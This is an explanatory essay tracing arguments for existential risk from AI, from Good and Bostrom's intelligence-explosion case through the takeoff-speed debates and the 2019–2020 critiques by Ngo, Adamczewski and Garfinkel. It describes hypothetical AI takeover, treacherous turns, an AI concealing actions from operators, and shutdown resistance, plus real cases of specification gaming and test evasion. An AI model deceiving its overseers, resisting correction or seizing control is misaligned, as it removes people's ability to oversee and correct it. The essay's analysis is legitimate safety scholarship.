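# The case for existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion, as rebuilt between 2019 and 2021

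## What was the classic argument for existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The classic argument for taking this risk seriously, and the best known until about 2018, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In this argument, one AI system quickly goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, gets far ahead of everyone else, and takes control of the world in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give it.

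The classic argument ends in an existential catastrophe, a term that covers more than extinction. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a world in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, under machines they can never again overrule. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

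### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest part of the argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good held that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he did not mean his argument mainly as a warning.

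Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made Good's proviso the main subject. He argued that an AI system might gain intelligence extremely fast, and that the obvious reason to suspect this is that it could improve itself. People do this only in a weak sense. What they learn helps them learn more, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. Yudkowsky also warned against reading human motives into a machine. It could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives his institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe that results from an intelligence explosion.

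Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) worked the case out at book length. Put together from these writings, the argument runs like this:

1. People build an AI system whose general intellectual ability roughly matches a human's.
2. The system improves itself, or its developers improve it very fast, until it far exceeds human ability.
3. Its rivals are still well behind, so it holds a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world.
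4. Its goal is not ours. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and nobody knows how to write down exactly what people value.
5. It uses its position to secure that goal. People might switch it off, and they occupy resources that it could use, so it takes away their power to interfere. The result is an existential catastrophe.

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) summarized much the same reasoning in a paragraph and credited it to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. His version makes explicit why nobody repairs the fault in time: once a system passes human level, it gets smarter too quickly for people to notice the wrong goal, and it then prevents them from modifying it or shutting it down.

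### Why the goal would be wrong, and why that would matter

The argument needs four more ideas to explain why a machine that people designed would end up with the wrong goal, and why a wrong goal would lead it to seize power rather than be a nuisance.

Misalignment is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives, not from lack of skill. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give a small real example in *Artificial Intelligence*, their philosophical survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk. Developers trained a system to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points scored along the way. It learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely instead of winning the race. This was misalignment because the system was skilled at earning points, which was the wrong objective, whereas hitting a wall through bad steering would have been incompetence.

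The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book, illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. Such a person would be very strange, but not contradictory. The thesis is only about what is possible, not about which goals real AI systems will have. It is meant to rebut the reassuring assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goal was a bad one.

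Müller and Cannon, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, accept the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" just means skill at finding means to an end. But they argue that a system general enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that plenty of people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. The reply seems fair, but it shows only that reflection isn't guaranteed and leaves open how common it would be in machines.

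Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal, so very different agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues point out that money would help even an AI system that only wants to prove mathematical theorems, because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Bostrom's list of such means contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The claim is about a wide variety of goals, not all of them, since an agent whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. Instrumental convergence can make a harmless goal dangerous. An extremely capable system that only wanted to count grass would have a reason to stop people from paving the yard or switching the system off.

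Bostrom used the idea of a "treacherous turn" to explain why people would not see the trouble coming while an AI system was still weak. The system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people and succeed. A system with bad goals has a reason to behave well if doing so gets it through its tests and out into the world.

Carlsmith cites a rudimentary precedent from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms copied themselves, so after each mutation his program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to detect. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so they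 sometimes passed the test. They did not plan this behaviour, which arose through mutation and selection. The case is good evidence that a system can pass a test without being safe, but it is no evidence that an AI system would set out to deceive anyone.

### How fast did Bostrom think it would go?

People have since disagreed about how much Bostrom's argument depended on a sudden leap. He classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He argued, "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive." He granted that a slow takeoff looks the most probable at first sight, since nothing in history has transformed the world within hours, and he ended the chapter by saying that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", a remark that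 Brundage quotes.

His reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do so. Bostrom called the formula only qualitative, because none of the three quantities has agreed units, but it shows what runaway growth would require.

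If effort and difficulty both stay constant, ability rises at a constant rate. Beyond what Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so effort grows along with ability. If difficulty stays constant, growth then becomes exponential. If difficulty is inversely proportional to ability, growth is faster still, and mathematically ability becomes infinite in a finite time. But if difficulty rises in proportion to ability, ability rises at a constant rate even after the crossover. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the system gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

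Bostrom gave reasons to expect the ratio of effort to difficulty to rise. A system near human level would attract money and talent, and later it would add its own labour. Difficulty might drop if a single missing insight had been holding back progress, if the system could suddenly read everything on the internet, or if its owners could buy much more hardware.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, laid this reasoning out in ten steps, some of which she had to supply herself, and said she did not think it held. The step she considered most controversial is that a high ratio of effort to difficulty will either produce explosive growth directly or bring the crossover close. She used Google as an example. If Google makes it 10% faster to find things with its search engine, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches,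 the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is weak. To reach the crossover, a company's products would have to do most of the company's work.

Grace reports Bostrom's conclusion as "a fast or medium takeoff looks likely". This is a prediction, not just one of a list of possibilities, though it is broader than the caricature of it because it allows for a takeoff lasting three years. The book's main conclusion is hedged twice. Gregor Betz's formal reconstruction of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), states it as the thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, with the explosion itself "a serious possibility". Brundage, who admired the book, found its treatment of these questions "highly tentative and caveated". On Betz's reading, however,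 the catastrophe still follows from an explosion, and the thesis does not cover a world without one.

### Five things that people call takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from some lower level of AI ability to a much higher and more dangerous one. Much confusion about the classic argument comes from the habit of using the one word for several different claims about that passage. Carlsmith separates five:

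- A fast takeoff takes little time.
- A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than an extrapolation from past trends would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with far more powerful AI abilities than anyone else.
- An intelligence explosion is explosive growth in AI ability, at least for a while, that comes from AI systems improving AI.
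- Recursive self-improvement is a particular system improving itself, then using its better abilities to do so again, and so on.

AI progress can be fast without being discontinuous, concentrated in one company, or driven by AI itself. Suppose that some score of AI ability has doubled every six months for ten years, that a dozen companies are all within three months of one another, and that the dangerous level is sixteen times the present one. The leading company reaches that level in two years, which is less time than most legislatures need to respond. The growth is still continuous, and extending the earlier trend would have predicted it. The leader's score is never more than about 1.4 times that of the company in last place. AI need not have contributed to the growth, since the companies may just have bought more chips each year.

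Bostrom described a "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power is already available when someone finds the right program. Carlsmith mentions this as a case where takeoff could be fast without any feedback loop. An intelligence explosion could also involve thousands of AI systems in many companies, each helping to design successors, without any system changing its own code. The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled usage here. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to the whole process, even at stages where humans still do almost all of the work.

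Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the scale. Yudkowsky observed, and Bostrom repeated, that people think of the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the range of intelligence, though the two are almost side by side on a scale of all possible minds. An AI system that improved at a steady rate could spend years below the narrow human range and then cross it in weeks, which would look like a leap to onlookers.

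The classic argument merged most of these ideas. Good contributed the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky stressed the single system that rewrites itself, and the decisive strategic advantage in step 3 requires concentration, which speed alone does not provide. Carlsmith writes that because of this history, some people assume that existential risk from misaligned AI requires some combination of the five. In his view, any of them could make an important difference, but serious risks can arise without them, and his own argument assumes none. Whether he is right depends on whether AI systems could still cause an existential catastrophe without the leap, if they improved along a visible trend and many actors controlled them at once, and on which premises that conclusion would then need.

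## Why did researchers stop assuming a sudden jump in AI ability?

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that powerful AI will come at the end of a fast but continuous build-up. The same month, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, reviewed the arguments it had found for a sudden leap and was not convinced by any of them. These doubts mattered a good deal because the classic argument relied on a sudden leap to explain how one system could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky did not share the doubts, and he answered Christiano's essay section by section in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

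### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano's case has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody will probably have a slightly worse AI system before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse system would already change the world almost as much. If both hold, world economic growth will not jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%, and the most powerful system will appear in a world that weaker ones have already transformed.

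Christiano supported this with an economic argument. If someone can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train a system that could merely transform the world, and earning enormous profits for those six months. He thought this pattern had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He wrote that the arguments for a jump in AI would pretty much persuade him if they were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in the nuclear case.

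He also turned the view into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

If output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100% in the fifth, it has multiplied by 2.2 before the fifth year begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth in the first four years is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%, output rises by only 55% before the fifth year, and the takeoff counts as fast even though growth picked up steadily. So the test measures how much the economy grows before the explosive year, which isn't quite the same as whether progress is smooth.

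"Slow" is a misleading word for any of this. The world economy has never grown at anything like 19% a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of part of Christiano's case, describes even his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view. Another post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, has a simple model of how little warning people might get. AI can replace human labour perfectly in this model, so that world output is just AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI produces as much as people do. Working backwards from that point, and holding human output constant at 1, gives these figures:

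| Years before the one-year doubling begins | AI output | World output | Growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

Any ordinary growth in human output is enough to make total output double over the four years before the explosive year, so this takeoff passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet two years before the explosive year, AI accounts for only a tenth of world output, and a year earlier most people might not have noticed anything unusual in the growth figures.

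Yudkowsky had a different complaint about the test. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back far more than technology does. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when design time is no longer the main obstacle to deploying vaccines. He seems right that world output is a poor measure of what AI systems can do. A world might fail the four-year test because AI ability jumped, or just because regulations such as building permits slowed growth.

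### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts asked how often any technology jumps. Its February 2018 review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measured a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) By then, the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It took the base rate for all technologies to be extremely low and looked for reasons to think AI would be different. It found no compelling ones, but it called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

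The evidence on the base rate comes from a longer project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until April 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical figures. Then they compared each figure with the earlier trend. Suppose a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that takes it to 800 has produced 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgment, it clearly broke from the past trend.

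*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress, of which 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

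Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Such jumps occurred about once in a thousand years per trend, but they accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's progress. Grace wrote that jumps had turned out more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". These results support scepticism about a jump in AI less strongly than the 2018 review had claimed. Anyone who expects such a jump still needs a reason specific to AI, but other technologies have jumped before.

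Only two of the trends were about AI, and both were smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 never got ten years ahead of the trend. Neither did AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that made important progress at labelling images. Grace acknowledged that two trends are not many. Neither of them covered the game of Go. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the danger, uses Go as an example of how briefly AI stays at human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

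The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how a jump can come out of smooth progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thought that the missile's jump of 1957 followed the same pattern, and that somebody watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted it. So a development can be a jump in one trend but steady progress in another, and people watching the second trend may be able to foresee it.

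### The arguments for a jump in AI

Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden jump came from human evolution. Humans and chimps are close relatives, and evolution took little time to get from their common ancestor to us, yet only humans build nuclear plants. If a small change in brain design made that much difference, a small change in the design of an AI system might as well. Christiano and AI Impacts gave much the same answer. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not the ability to do science, and it is unclear that humans were far ahead of earlier hominids on those measures. Engineers will aim at usefulness from the start, so the AI equivalent of a chimp would be far more useful than a chimp. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, but by the time anybody can build it,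 others should have systems nearly as good. AI Impacts added that human success may owe more to groups sharing knowledge through language than to smarter individuals.

Yudkowsky replied that the example is still evidence about which designs are possible, since a modest change to a brain that had evolved for chimp problems produced one that could handle almost any problem. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticizes Christiano's answer, although writing it moved its author only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That small shift seems about right, because the evolutionary record is good evidence that such a change exists but doesn't show whether engineers would find it early, while their systems were otherwise weak, or late, when it would cause a leap.

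Another possibility is that AI research lacks one key insight, and that ability will jump when somebody finds it. Christiano answered that this has not been common in the history of technology, and that past AI applications depended rather little on single insights. AI Impacts made the related point that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused a jump. Yudkowsky offered counterexamples, including fission weapons, the Go program AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding program from the company DeepMind that shocked specialists. These examples support the key-insight argument unevenly, because by Yudkowsky's own account AlphaFold 2 combined many pieces that already had precedents, and AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology. If so, these two programs suggest that a jump needs no great insight, which is a different reason to worry.

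The missing ingredient might be generality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. Christiano expected designers to want generality enough to accept slow and expensive systems, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky found that very plausible, but he denied that such a system would take five years to get anywhere interesting once somebody gave it a hundred times more computing power.

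Another argument for a sudden jump was that finding and training a system probably takes much more computation than running it, so whoever first succeeds may have enough spare hardware to run a vast number of copies at once. AI Impacts thought this argument rested on a confusion, since nearly all software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. A better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump that has already happened, but it can't start one. Similarly, if making a system bigger brought outsized gains, developers would already have bought the computing power to do it, unless the opportunity had only just appeared. This answer is convincing as long as the previous system really was only slightly worse, which is again Christiano's first premise.

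Another argument, about thresholds, is harder to dismiss. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island, so steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden change in what people can do with it. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary example in which guns fire at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Buyers would get a much better weapon at a much higher price, so the speed of guns would jump but their value for money would not. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But it is not clear that they were any cheaper for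 the same amount of destruction.

This answer covers only the abilities that somebody is paying for. Yudkowsky's example of a threshold was an AI system that hides its actions from its operators, which has reason to wait at 95% concealment and strike only when it reaches 100%. Companies are unlikely to spend a fortune making their systems better at deceiving them, so there is no reason to expect investment to smooth progress in that ability. The historical survey loosely supports this. In Grace's count, product features that were not the main point, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else, though those figures include jumps that she did not judge robust. The economic effects of AI could therefore grow smoothly while some ability that matters for human control jumps.

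Yudkowsky's general reply to Christiano was that some part of any process is continuous, but the outcome can still be abrupt. For example, the first nuclear pile to go critical had been almost critical an hour before.

Most of this left a sudden jump possible, but researchers, including Ben Garfinkel, became less confident in building a whole case on it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post from February 2020, disputes the view that the newer arguments about AI safety reflected a total change of assumptions. It argues that people had only become less confident in a discontinuous takeoff. In 2025, MIRI was still arguing that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI far beyond it. One of its reasons is that developers can sometimes increase computing power tenfold by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large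 a brain human evolution could produce.

Yudkowsky did not think the danger depended on whether AI ability jumped suddenly. He imagined a group that used fairly crude AI to persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, so that world output doubled over four years before anyone built dangerous AI. He commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

### Self-improvement, and the question in 2026

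Self-improvement was the original reason to expect an explosion, and researchers are still studying it. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. AI Impacts observed that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had misunderstood how such loops behave. He pointed out that in a nuclear pile, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, there is a huge difference between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

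The arithmetic partly supports him. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a burst dies away after totalling a thousand neutrons for each one at the start. At 1.001, it keeps growing and reaches about 22,000 times its original size after 10,000 generations. Doubling takes 693 generations, which neutrons get through very quickly. If each generation were a new AI model that took a month to build, doubling would take 58 years. So the threshold is real, but how sudden the change looks depends on how far past the threshold the loop gets and how long each cycle takes.

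Forethought's study of August 2026 emphasises this second quantity, the generation time. Bostrom's formula allowed ability to become infinite in a finite time under some assumptions. The study concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the generation time must shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles ability. If the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they take twelve months, then six, then four, then three (twelve divided by the number of the generation), the total time has no limit and ability never becomes infinite, though it still grows faster than any exponential. If no generation can take less than a month, perhaps because training runs and experiments need that long, growth eventually settles down to one doubling a month,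 which might still worry the people living through it.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* gives a reason to think an intelligence explosion is less likely than people commonly assume. There is currently no reliable way to ensure that a more capable system shares its creator's goals. That is a reason for people not to build systems smarter than themselves, and an AI system would have the same reason not to build a smarter successor. The argument applies well to a system that has its own goals and can refuse the work, but less well to one that does research because its developers tell it to, or one that has worked out how to pass its goals on.

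In July 2026 nine economists were still working on the more basic question of whether using AI to improve AI will speed up progress. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI development. Their paper, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026), goes through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The two METR authors note that AI capabilities have grown rapidly over the past five years, and ask whether to expect an acceleration. The rapid growth does not settle that by itself, since buying more chips could have produced it without any help from AI. The authors also complain that the loose use of "recursive self-improvement" has caused a lot of confusion.

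Some of that confusion is about what an acceleration would prove. AI Impacts pointed out in 2018 that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. If AI ability took twelve months to double, then eleven, then ten, and so on down to six, as AI systems took over more of the research, the pace would double in under five years, yet anyone who extrapolated from the previous doubling would never be wrong by more than a month. The speed-up also would not have to put one company ahead of the others. AI Impacts thought that a decisive strategic advantage arguably does require some large discontinuity. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research would therefore support the classic argument's claim about rapid improvement, but it would give little support to the further claim that one system leaves all its rivals behind.

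## What did the stocktakes of 2019 and 2020 find wrong with the classic argument?

After researchers began to doubt the sudden jump, some who took AI risk seriously re-examined the classic argument to see how much of it still held. They found that several steps depended on the jump and that others had gaps whether or not it happened, though none of them concluded that AI is safe. The newer arguments avoided some of these faults but existed mostly as blog posts.

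### Six arguments for one conclusion

At a conference on beneficial AI around the start of 2019, Ngo noticed how much people's reasons for working on AI safety varied. He had previously taken these reasons for facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* he sorted them into six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. One was the classic argument. The other five were roughly these:

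- Nobody knows how to make an AI system try to do a particular thing, even if they can describe that thing perfectly. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up with quite different goals.
- AI systems that people build without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence become the world's main economic actors. Companies that slow down to align them lose to companies that don't, and in time the systems' decisions become too complex for people to correct.
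- No human is safe with absolute power over a very long time, so even a system that faithfully carried out a kind person's values might lead to a bad future.
- People might use AI to invent weapons or run an unshakeable dictatorship, and bugs or hackers might wreck some enormous project that AI manages, such as climate engineering.
- AI will have huge effects of some kind. At the least it should matter as much as the industrial revolution. At most it would make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, with something else in control.

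As Ngo states the six, only the classic argument has a system gaining intelligence so quickly that nobody can correct it in time.

He did not find it very reassuring that so many arguments pointed the same way, because weak arguments are easy to make up and one strong one would be enough. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons for them change, that is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. He also offered a comparison in the field's defence, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, a person might have feared that someone would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety was in 2019, and it would have been right to worry. The comparison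 is a fair defence of people who had different reasons all along, but it is less help to anyone who gave up one reason and stayed just as worried because of another they found later.

Ngo cited Garfinkel's 2018 talk "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" for the comparison with the industrial revolution. In the talk, Garfinkel noted that a technology can change everything without giving the people who see it coming any way to steer it. When a reader pressed him on this in 2020, he gave the example of farming. Early communities were rivals with little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises. Farming gave an edge to whoever took it up, so its spread was close to inevitable, even though there is some evidence that people often preferred hunting and gathering. Garfinkel agreed that such comparisons get weaker the faster AI takes off. If the first AGI were more powerful than the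 rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have a huge effect on the future. The assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities had therefore supported both the claim that AI is dangerous and the claim that people could do something about it in advance.

### What depended on the jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, worked out which parts of Bostrom's case relied on a discontinuous jump in AI ability. He described *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), the assumption of such a jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. That conclusion is stronger than the hedged one Betz found in the book, and Adamczewski thought it depended on the jump because three of the steps leading to it did.

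One of these steps is that an AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage. To take control of the world, a system has to outmatch every other AI system as well as every human, since people could use the other systems against it. It might be a better strategist than any human and still face a dozen rival systems that are almost as good. Only a jump in capability, or something else that kept the other systems far behind, would leave it without close rivals.

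The jump also supports the claim that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error. After a jump, the first system whose faults matter can also stop anyone from fixing them, so the designers get one try. If ability grows gradually, the same faults should appear earlier, in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and engineers can learn from them.

Gradual progress also makes a treacherous turn less likely. To carry one out, a system must be able both to work out that it should hide its goals and to hide them well. A sudden jump in capability could provide both abilities at once. With gradual progress, some systems would probably try to deceive people before they were good at it and get caught.

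Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the piece for his newsletter, was not satisfied with the idea that people would fix misalignment early on. An obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and a company may keep using a system that is aligned enough to be useful at its present level. Shah expected people to handle the problem, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, and he said that nobody had a good specific account of how they would do it. Adamczewski's claim still holds, since all three steps become less likely without a jump, but Shah's objection suggests that they may not become very unlikely.

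Someone who doubts that there will be a jump in AI capabilities can also have reason to prepare for one. A one in ten chance of a jump as dangerous as Bostrom thought would justify a good deal of preparation, but it wouldn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Adamczewski then went through the newer arguments. Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but kept the focus on alignment. They argued that if people deploy misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values may gradually lose their influence over the future. Shah pointed out that this argument depends on the gap between AI systems and people, not the gap between the leading system and its rivals, and steady progress can produce the first gap without the second. Other authors had moved away from alignment. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or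 that competition would erode what people value.

None of these arguments relies crucially on a jump. But the harms from misuse, war and competition would rarely be existential in scale, and Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the harms they described would count as existential. He also complained that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one. They still lacked an explanation of why misuse or war should be a special worry about AI, when any powerful technology might bring them.

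### A brain in a box

Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic argument at greater length in an interview. He recorded it about a year before Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published it as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Bostrom's book had first drawn him into the field, and he had found its argument quite convincing. He focused on the classic argument partly because it was much more fully developed than any of its successors, so there was more to check.

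Many machine-learning researchers had already dismissed the argument without saying where it went wrong. Garfinkel had some sympathy with them. Nobody could describe the catastrophe in realistic detail. He also recalled that Bostrom's chapter on giving AI systems goals had only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the technique of training a system by rewarding it. And people usually make technology safe because they have strong reasons to, as they do when they build bridges. But Garfinkel thought these were only reasons to be sceptical at the outset, and he wanted to find the faulty steps in the argument.

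Garfinkel's first objection concerned a step before the intelligence explosion. Many versions of the argument seemed to him to assume a "brain in a box" scenario, a term he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI spends years doing only narrow things, such as driving cars or reading medical scans, and changes the world rather little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as good as a person at almost everything. Defenders of the classic argument had written a great deal about the leap from that point to superintelligence, but Garfinkel could recall nothing in Bostrom's book that argued for the earlier leap, even though the rest of the story starts from it.

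Garfinkel found it easier to imagine AI systems learning to do more of what people do each year, while individual systems also became more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems would also exist. His colleague Eric Drexler doubted that general systems would ever play a very large role, since specialised ones often perform better. At the time, it was easier to build a program that played one Atari game well than one that played them all. The rise of general-purpose language models since then is evidence against Drexler's view but not Garfinkel's.

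Gradual change would not solve the problem by itself. Garfinkel noted that people can see climate change coming and still handle it badly, but he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed in a day. Computers will not become 10,000 times faster overnight, though a breakthrough like the proof of a theorem can come at any time. People would also see small failures before large ones. His example was a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object.

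Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether narrow systems that were very good at programming AI might still produce the leap. Garfinkel answered that applied science isn't a single task. The staff of a chip company do many different things to produce a new chip, and AI would take these over bit by bit, so there would be no particular year in which science became automated.

Søren Elverlin, who replied to the interview in a video for an online reading group, thought Lempel should have pressed harder at this point, and Lempel later agreed. Lempel had asked about programming AI, but the answer was about science in general. The difference matters because AI could take over the tasks in AI research sooner than those in chip manufacturing. Both involve many tasks, but more of those in AI research are done entirely on computers.

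### Thermostats and dusty sofas

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis, so he did not count on a clever machine to reject a bizarre goal. But he disputed a picture of AI development that often accompanied the thesis. In this picture, one group of people makes AI systems steadily more intelligent while another tries to work out what goals to give them, and disaster follows if the second group hasn't finished in time.

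He argued that people usually give a machine its goal and its ability in the same process. A thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes it reasonable to describe the thermostat as trying to keep a room at a steady temperature, and it also enables the thermostat to do so. The rules that programmers wrote for the chess computer Deep Blue likewise made it behave as if it wanted to win and made it good at winning. In reinforcement learning, a system starts out behaving more or less at random, and its apparent goal takes shape as its skill improves.

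Garfinkel's main example was a house-cleaning robot whose designers write a line of code that rewards it for reducing dust. In simulation, it learns to throw out valuable things that happen to be dusty and to rip open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. This is objective misspecification, where designers give a system an objective that differs from what they want. But they would notice the problem long before the robot became superintelligent, and nobody would buy it. To make a robot that people want, they must first find a better way to convey what they care about, such as letting the robot learn from human feedback. Developers then need progress on alignment before they can build useful systems, which makes the deadline less pressing.

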